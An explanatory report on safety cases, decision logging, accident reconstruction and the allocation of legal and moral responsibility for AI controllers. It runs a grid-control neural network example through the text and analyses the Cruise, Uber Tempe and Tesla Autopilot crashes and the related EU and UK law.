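Most of this case does not depend on anyone being able to explain the system's recommendations. The exception, in the second row, is bad advice that passes the load-flow check. An operator might catch such advice if a display shows that it depends on a meter with a history of faults. The company would need evidence from its own trial that the display works, because experiments with professionals give little reason to assume that it will. The company could also install a second meter so that it relies less on the display.

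A single fault can undermine more than one of the four claims. If the network gives bad advice once in 50 cases and the load-flow calculation independently misses one bad action in 100, bad advice would pass the check once in 5,000 recommendations. But in the company's acceptance tests, a quarter of the wrong recommendations come from a faulty meter reading that the calculation also uses. If the same share applied in service and the calculation missed all of these recommendations, bad advice would pass about once in 200, or 25 times as often. The input monitor may also miss the faulty reading if it looks normal.

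Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem with programs written by separate teams. Such programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for every team. The company should therefore measure how often its protections fail together instead of multiplying their separate failure rates.

### What the operator can truthfully say

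Suppose that the energy regulator later asks why an operator accepted one recommendation. If the operator followed the procedure, a truthful answer could be:

> "The line was carrying 430 MW and is rated at 400. The neural network recommended opening one breaker and closing another. I don't know why it recommended that action over the alternatives. The load-flow calculation predicted 370 MW on the line and no overload elsewhere. The network and the calculation rely on the same meter, so I compared it with the meter at the other end of the line, and the readings matched. There was no warning about unusual inputs. I had time to refuse and reduce generation instead. I accepted because the predicted result was within our limits and I had no sign that the readings were wrong."

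This justifies the decision without explaining the network. An operator who did not compare the meters has to leave out the sentence about that comparison, which makes the justification noticeably weaker. The operator also cannot claim that the action was the best one available, because the calculation tested only one action. Saying that the network chose the action "because of" some reading on the screen would also be risky, unless engineers have tested the fidelity of that kind of explanation.

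### Who looks for the flaw?

People arguing that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. They may list only the hazards they have already dealt with, treat an ambiguous test result as a pass, and stop looking once every claim has a document attached. A supplier with a delivery date has a further reason to stop. The format of a safety case can make this worse, because a tidy tree of claims looks convincing even when a branch is missing.

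Safety analyses can be wrong even when the people who produce them are honest. In the talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) discusses claims that accidents are extremely improbable. He says that the intensive and expensive analyses behind these claims are "so often wrong", and that the problem is not human wickedness.

Defenders of safety cases reply that someone independent should challenge each case. AMLAS requires independent verification, and the more critical the model is, the more independent the verifiers should be, up to coming from a different organisation. But this rule covers the testing of the model and does not guarantee that anyone will challenge the argument connecting the test results to the top claim.

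The grid company could give an outside team the last column of the table and pay it to find a case that defeats a claim. The team might trace every meter that feeds both the network and the load-flow calculation, or search the simulator for switching actions that look safe in steady flow but immediately trip a line. The team's fee should not depend on what it finds. The company should send any unresolved objections to the regulator with the safety case.

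This is a good answer to selective evidence, but outsiders can miss the same problems as the authors. If both teams use the same simulator, neither will find an error in it. Some of the challenge should therefore come from other sources, such as measurements from the real grid and operators who remember incidents the simulator has never reproduced, though even a very good challenger can't supply the missing 30 million hours of evidence.

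### What retraining reopens

Retraining can make a network unsafe in states where the old version was safe, so engineers who follow AMLAS must repeat the deployment stage, including the integration tests, for every update. They also need to revisit the third, fourth and fifth stages because the data and the model have changed.

In the grid company's case, the claim about the load-flow check mostly survives, because the calculation does not use the network's parameters. The other three claims need new evidence:

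- Operators may have learned to recognise the old network's mistakes, so the company has to repeat at least part of the simulator trial with the new network's errors.
- The new training data may cover different grid states, so engineers must recheck the boundaries of the operating domain and the input monitor.
- Performance monitoring needs a new baseline, and the confidence percentages on the screen need a new calibration test.

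Any proofs about the old network and fidelity tests of its explanations also lapse.

The old network's failure-free hours may not be good evidence that the retrained network is safe. Littlewood and Strigini warn against carrying over such evidence after a software repair, since a bad repair can increase the failure rate without limit. Newer Bayesian methods do not yet settle whether the evidence can be carried over after retraining. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues name retraining as a change that puts old evidence in doubt, but their calculation keeps the system fixed and changes only its surroundings. Weather records can support a belief that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, but no comparable record exists to show that parameters nobody has used before are no more dangerous than the old ones.

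The company can safely collect some new evidence through a shadow deployment, in which the retrained network receives live readings while operators keep using the old one. Engineers compare the two networks' recommendations and run load-flow calculations wherever they differ. A shadow deployment doesn't show how operators would respond to the new advice, so the company should still introduce the retrained network in one control room first.

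Before the first approval, the company and the regulator should agree on which later changes will need a new approval. Retraining on another year of data from the same grid might require only repeating the tests and an independent review, while adding new inputs or allowing new kinds of switching would require reviewing the whole case again.

Frequent retraining also limits the operating experience behind each version, which simulator scores do not measure. A company that retrains every month never has more than about 730 hours of experience with one version in one control room. Even a month without failures supports only the claim that the version fails less than once in about 240 hours, so a slightly better score may not justify replacing a version with years of safe service.

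## Recording what the system did and reconstructing accidents

A company that retrains its neural network every few months may have to account for advice from a version it no longer uses. If a blackout follows a switching action, investigators will want to replay the decision, which means giving that version the same inputs and checking that it makes the same recommendation. They can do this only if the company stored the version and its inputs at the time. Once a replay works, they can apply explanation methods to the decision, or change one reading at a time to find out which readings mattered.

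### What to store

For the overloaded line, investigators would need six kinds of record.

| Record | In the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the network received them | Every meter reading, after any processing | Did the inputs contain the overload? |
| Version | Parameters, code and settings in use | Which network gave the advice? |
| Output and confidence | The two breakers and the displayed percentage | What did the network recommend? |
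| Action of the safety layer | The load-flow result and any blocked switching | Did the check work? |
| What the operator saw | Screen contents and alarms, with times | What could the operator have known? |
| What the operator did | Acceptance or refusal, other commands, calls | Who changed the grid, and when? |

The recorded inputs must be the processed ones, because software often alters readings before they reach the model. Suppose the line's meter drops out for a minute and the software substitutes the last good reading, 380 MW. Engineers later correct the company's archive to the true value, 430 MW. In a replay from the archive, the network would recommend relieving an overload, but in service it received a normal reading and recommended nothing. A version number is also of little use unless the company has kept that version and can still run it.

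Recording data from a plant with ordinary sensors takes little storage. Two hundred 4-byte signals, each recorded ten times a second, produce 8,000 bytes per second. That is about 690 MB a day, or roughly 250 GB a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. An 8-byte timestamp for each set of readings adds 1 per cent.

Camera images need far more storage. One 640 by 480 colour camera taking ten uncompressed images a second produces about 800 GB a day, more than 1,000 times as much. A carmaker may therefore compress the images or keep only those taken around certain events. The second option requires someone to decide beforehand what counts as an event.

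### Why a replay can fail

A controller's output may depend on its internal state as well as its current inputs. ACAS Xu, for example, chooses which of its 45 networks to run based partly on its previous advisory, so an investigator who had the five current inputs but not that advisory might run the wrong network. Controllers that track moving objects store much more history. Either the recorder has to save this internal state regularly, or the investigator has to start the replay from a moment when the state is known, such as the last restart.

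A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, so the same question can produce different advice. Storing the random seed helps reproduce the advice only if the software and hardware are also the same, because differences in rounding between processors can change an output. The company should therefore store the original output as the evidence of what the operator received. If a supplier runs the model on its own servers and deletes the old version, nobody can replay the decision.

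Randomness also weakens the causal analysis that Yaacov and colleagues applied to simulated car crashes. If the controller chooses at random, a crash that disappears when the investigator removes an obstacle might have disappeared even with the obstacle in place, so the investigator has to repeat each run many times.

Clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose the load-flow result reaches the screen at 14:03:06 and the operator accepts the recommendation at 14:03:07. If the clock that times the operator's commands is two seconds slow, the log records the acceptance at 14:03:05, and the operator seems to have ignored the check. The company should synchronise its clocks and record how far each one has drifted.

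The company can find many of these problems before an accident by replaying a random sample of each day's decisions and comparing the results with the stored outputs. If they differ, something is missing from the record, and engineers can still add it.

### EASA's three uses of recorded data

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper has two objectives on recording. Under EXP-09, the applicant should provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the end user. Under EXP-08, the recorded data should also include the results of the monitors that check the system's inputs, outputs and confidence. An investigator can then find out whether a monitor had detected unfamiliar inputs before the accident.

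The organisation using the system needs the data to monitor whether its operations are safe. An airline, for example, might add parameters from the AI to its existing flight data monitoring programme. The applicant, usually the developer, needs data from daily operation to check whether the system still behaves as expected, for instance whether the inputs have drifted away from those assumed during development. Official accident investigators need the data to reconstruct the sequence of events.

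For the two kinds of monitoring, EASA expects enough data to identify each departure from expected behaviour, along with its time and severity. The data must also show the order of inputs and outputs during the departure and make it possible to study long-term trends. The people entitled to the data need timely access and tools that convert it into a readable form, so raw files that only the supplier can open would not be enough.

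Investigators must also be able to tell when communication between the system and its user broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of the workstation. In an aircraft, the memory must survive a crash and keep its contents for long periods without power. Recorders used only for monitoring do not need this protection. One recorder may serve several uses, and EASA often prefers a dedicated recorder outside the AI system. A failure of the AI is less likely to destroy evidence stored in a separate recorder.

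EASA considers only official safety investigations, which aim to prevent accidents rather than establish who was responsible. Operators may resist workstation cameras if their employer can use the recordings to discipline them, so the company should decide who may see them before it installs the cameras.

### What the law requires companies to keep

EASA's guidance sets no retention period. Binding rules are more specific about time but mostly ask for less data.

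| Rule | What the record must cover | How long |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| EU Machinery Regulation, decision data | Safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems in machinery with "self-evolving" behaviour | One year after collection |
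| EU Machinery Regulation, software log | Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload |
| UN Regulation 157 | Events such as activation, a request for the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre or a detected collision | Until newer events overwrite them |

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs that it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. The grid company's contract should therefore state who controls which logs, or each party may assume that the other has them. For most systems, Article 12 describes the purposes of logging but doesn't list the data to be recorded. A system that recorded one line of text per recommendation might comply, although nobody could replay its decisions.

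The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, well before its new AI requirements take effect. It is unclear whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as "self-evolving", so a cautious manufacturer would record the network's safety decisions. The manufacturer keeps this data only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. An injured worker would need another legal basis to obtain it.

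UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically while a driver stands ready to take over. Its data recorder stores the type of event, the reason for it where relevant, and the date and time to the second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version. These records can show whether the car or the driver was in control, but not what the car's sensors detected. UN regulators drafted broader rules for automated driving systems, for adoption in 2026. Manufacturers of driverless vehicles should take their list of events from the adopted version of those rules, because Regulation 157 includes events that require a driver, such as a request to take over.

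An inquiry can easily outlast six months or a year, so a company should suspend all deletion as soon as an incident occurs.

### The Cruise crash: what the car perceived

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), and the Nissan's driver fled. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) later released reports by two firms it had hired, a legal report by Quinn Emanuel and an engineering report by Exponent. Stanford CIS (2024), a Stanford centre for internet law, criticises how heavily the engineering report is redacted.

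The table gives Exponent's timeline, in seconds before or after the taxi touched the pedestrian.

| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The taxi detects the pedestrian and classifies her correctly |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.3 | The taxi classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to steer and brake because something occupies the road ahead |
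| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

Before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the taxi's software had predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision. It checked whether either path would cross the taxi's, but did not account for what would happen if the Nissan and the pedestrian collided.

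Analysts disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided her. Exponent calculated that it would have missed her completely if it had begun to brake 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its lane. Yet the report concludes that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, more than two seconds earlier. The redactions hide how Exponent reconciled the two statements. Koopman (2024) uses the same data in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* to argue that the taxi had time to stop. He also points out that it had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone when it arrived.

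### Why it pulled over with a person beneath it

After the impact, the taxi's software used the object's last tracked position to work out which side had been hit. Just before contact, the lidar sensors (which measure distance with laser light) had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, so the tracked position was wrong and the software classified the collision as a side impact.

A side impact triggered a pull-over in the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify its position as a suitable place to stop.

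After a collision, the software treated everything other than a vehicle as a person, so losing track of the fact that the object was a person did not cause this decision. Exponent calls the mistaken detection of a side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, but according to Exponent, correcting either one would have kept the taxi still. In Yaacov and colleagues' terms, each was a necessary explanation by itself, so an engineer has reason to fix both.

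The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a left-side camera throughout the dragging, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. It stopped the taxi because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. Without that mismatch, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash, so a log that recorded only faults would not have shown its cause.

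### What the logs showed, and when

The taxi recorded the whole event. Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the collision but not the dragging. A 45-second video from nine cameras, which did show the dragging, became available at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not notify anyone at Cruise until 6:28 a.m. because it first had to process all the taxi's other data. An engineer had already worked out from data at the remote assistance centre that the taxi had moved with the pedestrian underneath, and had told colleagues at 3:45 a.m.

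The record of what people saw was much less complete. According to an employee's notes, one remote assistance worker reported seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing bumps, and another saw the taxi already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them. As Fortune (2024) observes, the investigation reconstructed nearly every detail of the accident but could not establish what the remote team saw. A contractor at the scene had taken more than 100 photographs and videos, some showing a trail of blood. Cruise's database recorded who opened it but not which files they viewed.

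EASA expects recordings to cover the user's workstation, which would address part of this gap. Koopman adds that neither report describes a methodical effort to preserve the vehicle's configuration and communication logs, beyond downloading the vehicle's data.

### What Cruise told regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Notes from a preparatory meeting describe the taxi's second movement as the "biggest issue". But Cruise planned to play the full video and wait for questions.

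Before the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA emailed to ask how the taxi behaved "following impact" and whether it could tell that someone was trapped. At the meeting, a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Despite the emailed questions, one Cruise manager later argued that the regulator could have asked about it.

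California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) maintains that the video it saw ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise employees present recalled playing the full version, and an examination of the presenter's computer could not establish which version he had shown. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the full video without interruption that afternoon, and they asked about the dragging.

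Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging, although the form asked for details of what happened after the crash. A paralegal drafted the report, and senior staff reviewed it. In its next report, a week later, Cruise said there were no updates. The taxi had stopped for only about a twentieth of a second before moving again, but Cruise continued to tell journalists that it "came to a complete stop immediately", even after the company's leaders had learned that it had moved again.

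Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership at Cruise and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that the company intended to mislead them. The firm had not interviewed the regulators. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

NHTSA learned of the dragging from the full video, which Cruise sent a few hours after the meeting. Because NHTSA had its own copy, it could discover what Cruise's dishonest account had left out. The DMV had no copy and learned of the dragging from another agency.

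### The consequences

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff.

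In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. That November, more than 13 months after the crash, it accepted a $500,000 fine in an agreement with the US Department of Justice and admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

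Quinn Emanuel recommended that both a regulatory lawyer and a senior engineer or safety officer approve every accident report, and that Cruise amend its reports promptly when it learns new facts. The grid company could adopt both rules and require each report to cover the whole period from the first abnormal reading until the grid is stable again. It could also agree to send the energy regulator a copy of the original logs automatically after any blackout, so the regulator does not have to rely on extracts the company chooses.

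## Deciding who answers for the outcome

Complete logs can show the energy regulator what the neural network, the load-flow check and the operator each did before a blackout, but not who should answer for it. That depends on what each party had agreed to do, could have known and could have changed. The grid company should settle these questions before the neural network enters service, because after a blackout every party has a reason to blame another.

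### What each party can know and change

| Party | What it can know | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, who trains the network | Training data, test results, known weaknesses | The model, and whether to sell it for this use |
| Integrator, who connects it to the control room | How readings reach the network and how it interacts with alarms and checks | Interfaces, time limits, which protections stay active |
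| Operating organisation | Its own grid, its staff and the network's record in service | Training, staffing, and whether to keep using the network |
| Operator | The present state of the grid, the recommendation and the load-flow result | Whether one action goes ahead |
| Regulator | What companies report and what inspectors find | Permission, conditions and penalties |

The operator has almost no influence over the design, but is the only person who can refuse a particular switching action. The operator's acceptance is also the last human act in the log, so an investigator working backwards from the blackout will find it first.

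### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave nobody who can fairly be blamed for what they do. He reasoned that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and can control it. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it behaves, and a user who ignores the instructions takes over the responsibility. But when a machine learns its behaviour, the maker and the user may both be unable to predict what it will do, so blaming either of them would be unfair. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

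The argument is strongest for a machine that keeps learning in service. The grid company's network stays fixed between releases, so its developer can test the version that operators will use. Responsibility also doesn't require predicting every output. In the comparison with the decision tree, the network failed on 2 per cent of simulated overloads. The developer couldn't have said in advance which real overload the network would mishandle, but could have told the company to expect such failures and guard against them.

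In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described nearly the opposite problem, in which people blame an operator who had only limited control over what an automated system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447.

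Tom Lawton and colleagues make a related argument about medicine in *Clinicians Risk Becoming 'Liability Sinks' for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If an AI recommends a treatment and a clinician has the final say, the clinician may do little more than quickly check the recommendation. Yet the clinician remains legally accountable for the decision, without understanding the recommendation well enough or having practical control over how the AI reached it. In England, an employer normally pays for its employees' negligence, so the clinician may not have to pay the damages personally, but a professional disciplinary hearing still concerns the clinician alone.

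Matthias's responsibility gap and Elish's moral crumple zone can occur in the same accident. If nobody seems to be at fault but the public expects someone to be, the person at the controls is easy to blame.

### Two replies

One reply is to insist on "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu trace its philosophical basis to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and that they own. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted this to machines in 2018 with two conditions. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned (tracking), and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it (tracing).

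These conditions don't require anyone to steer the machine from moment to moment, so designers and managers, as well as operators, can satisfy them. But they are hard to turn into a test, so a supplier could put a "stop" button on the screen and claim that it provides control. Liu and Xu acknowledge that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition and that international humanitarian law does not yet include it.

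*Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, by Zoe Porter and colleagues, separates four senses of "responsible": role responsibility (a duty that comes with a position), causal responsibility (having contributed to an event), moral responsibility (deserving praise or blame) and legal liability. An operator who follows every procedure but accepts bad advice has causal responsibility for the resulting blackout, but may have fulfilled the role perfectly and deserve no blame. The company may still have to pay compensation.

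This separation makes Matthias's gap much smaller, because his argument concerns moral responsibility and the other three kinds can exist without it. A victim can receive compensation, and an engineer can have a duty to find the fault, even if nobody deserves blame. But the separation doesn't determine who should have which duty, and the next two crashes show how important that assignment is.

### Tempe, 2018: what the car did

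On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

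| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
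| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | – | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The system detected Herzberg in good time, when she was about 350 feet (107 m) away, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. When the classification briefly stayed the same, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

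Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the safety driver was supposed to take over, but the system didn't alert the driver when the delay began. The system was designed not to brake hard after the delay if braking within its limits would only soften the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

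A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how these choices combined. When the delay began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. Immediate braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. But the system also limited how quickly its braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. With that limit in place, removing only the delay would have gained little, because the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph.

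### Tempe: the safety driver and the company

Vasquez was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. According to records, her phone was streaming a television programme. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

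The investigators also found that Uber had made such inattention more likely and more dangerous:

- About five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.
- It had cameras facing the drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings.
- It switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its system was driving, because the two radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. In a Volvo simulation that assumed perfect sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
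- It had no corporate safety plan and no dedicated safety manager.

The NTSB notes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times. The company relied on the safety driver to make up for known weaknesses in the system, though research had long shown that people are bad at this kind of monitoring.

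The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

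### Who was prosecuted

The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before and passed the case to another county because of this conflict of interest. In March 2019, that county's attorney concluded in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons. The NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture eight months later.

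Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program and that Uber should share the blame. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

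Vasquez does not fully fit Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which describes people with little control. She could see the road, understood her task and had a brake pedal, and she did not need to know why the software kept changing its classification in order to brake. In Porter's terms, she failed in her role, contributed to the death and deserves some blame. The same is true of Uber, which had months in which it could have restored the second driver, watched its own recordings or allowed the car to brake. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who had a few seconds to act.

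Matthias's responsibility gap is hard to find here. Uber's engineers could not have predicted the exact sequence of labels, but they knew that a system under development would misclassify objects, and they trained their safety drivers to expect pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. The company was also able to fix the problem, and within nine months it had changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed.

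### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Of the two people standing beside it, Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo survived.

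In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and McGee responsible for the rest. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla was to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee's inattention was at least as clear as Vasquez's, but the jury did not treat it as a full defence for Tesla.

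The plaintiffs had trouble getting the evidence because Tesla said it did not have key data about the crash, as Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. They hired a hacker known for recovering data from damaged Teslas, who found it within minutes in a copy of the contents of the car's Autopilot computer. According to an extract from their article in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025), the data had been marked for deletion, and the computer's contents confirmed that Tesla had received a snapshot of the collision moments after the crash. Tesla later acknowledged in court that it had the data. Most victims could not count on finding such an expert or still having the computer.

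Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The plaintiffs argue that the jury had enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames the driver's recklessness and denies that any defect caused the collision.

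Business groups support Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) objects that the verdict would expand product liability into a duty to adopt features that are not industry standard. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, that limit would be about $128 million.

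The appeal was still undecided on 9 November 2026, when Tesla was again urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley (2026), *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Until the court rules, a manufacturer should not treat the one-third share as a settled measure of its responsibility, or assume that a driver's carelessness will shield it from liability.

### How European law shifts the burden of opacity

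A person harmed by an opaque controller may be unable to prove what was wrong with it. The European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 shifts part of that difficulty to the manufacturer. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

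The new directive expressly treats software as a product. As before, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having been careless. An injured person, such as a patient who suffers brain damage while a learned controller is running a ventilator, must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier.

1. The patient's lawyers present enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as a monitor record of falling oxygen while the controller reduced the pressure.
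2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the ventilator was defective.
4. If the manufacturer does disclose it, but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the patient shows they are likely.
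5. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The directive's preamble mentions products that lack legally required logging. A supplier that saves money on logs may therefore lose a case it would have won with good records.

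Opacity alone does not create a presumption, because the patient must still show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer may also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. Courts will have to decide how the defence applies to a network that fails on an input nobody had tried. It should be weak where a simulator or verifier could have found the failure.

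The directive would offer less protection in the case of the overloaded line. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of non-professional data. A patient injured when a blackout stopped a ventilator might have a claim against the neural network's supplier, but a shop that lost a day's sales would not. The grid company could not claim either, so it has to protect itself through its contract. It could also become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the network outside the supplier's control, and retraining the network in-house might count as such a modification.

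The European Commission also proposed a directive to help people bring fault-based claims involving AI systems, but withdrew it in 2025. National law still governs those claims, and the rules on evidence vary between member states.

### Moving responsibility to an authorised company

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. A vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if a company, the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how it drives. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the vehicle drives. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over when the vehicle signals a handover, but only after a transition period. For journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator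 oversees the vehicle.

In effect, the law treats Porter's senses of responsibility separately. The regulator can fine the company or suspend its authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime to give the authorities false safety information or withhold it, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. Under a separate Act of 2018, the insurer compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

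The immunity would not have helped Vasquez or McGee. Under the Act, a vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody has to monitor it in order to intervene immediately. If a system needs constant supervision, the driver remains responsible, however poorly people supervise. The Act therefore removes the crumple zone only for the most capable vehicles, not for those that depend most on human attention.

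Most of the regime also still needs detailed regulations. The Act became law in May 2024, and in June 2025 the government said it aimed to start pilots of passenger services in spring 2026 and implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

### Assigning duties before deployment

No comparable statute covers the grid company's network, but the company can allocate responsibility the same way in its contracts and procedures. Nobody should have to answer for something they could neither understand nor stop. Understanding here means knowing enough to carry out the duty, and doesn't require following the network's parameters.

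1. **List the failures.** The company can start with the events that would defeat each claim in its safety case.
2. **Find out who could know and who could act.** The test is what a party could have discovered with reasonable effort. Otherwise Uber could have excused itself by saying that it had not watched its own recordings.
3. **Give each duty to a party that can do both.** If one party has the knowledge and another has the power, the company must pass on the information, pass on the power or change the design.
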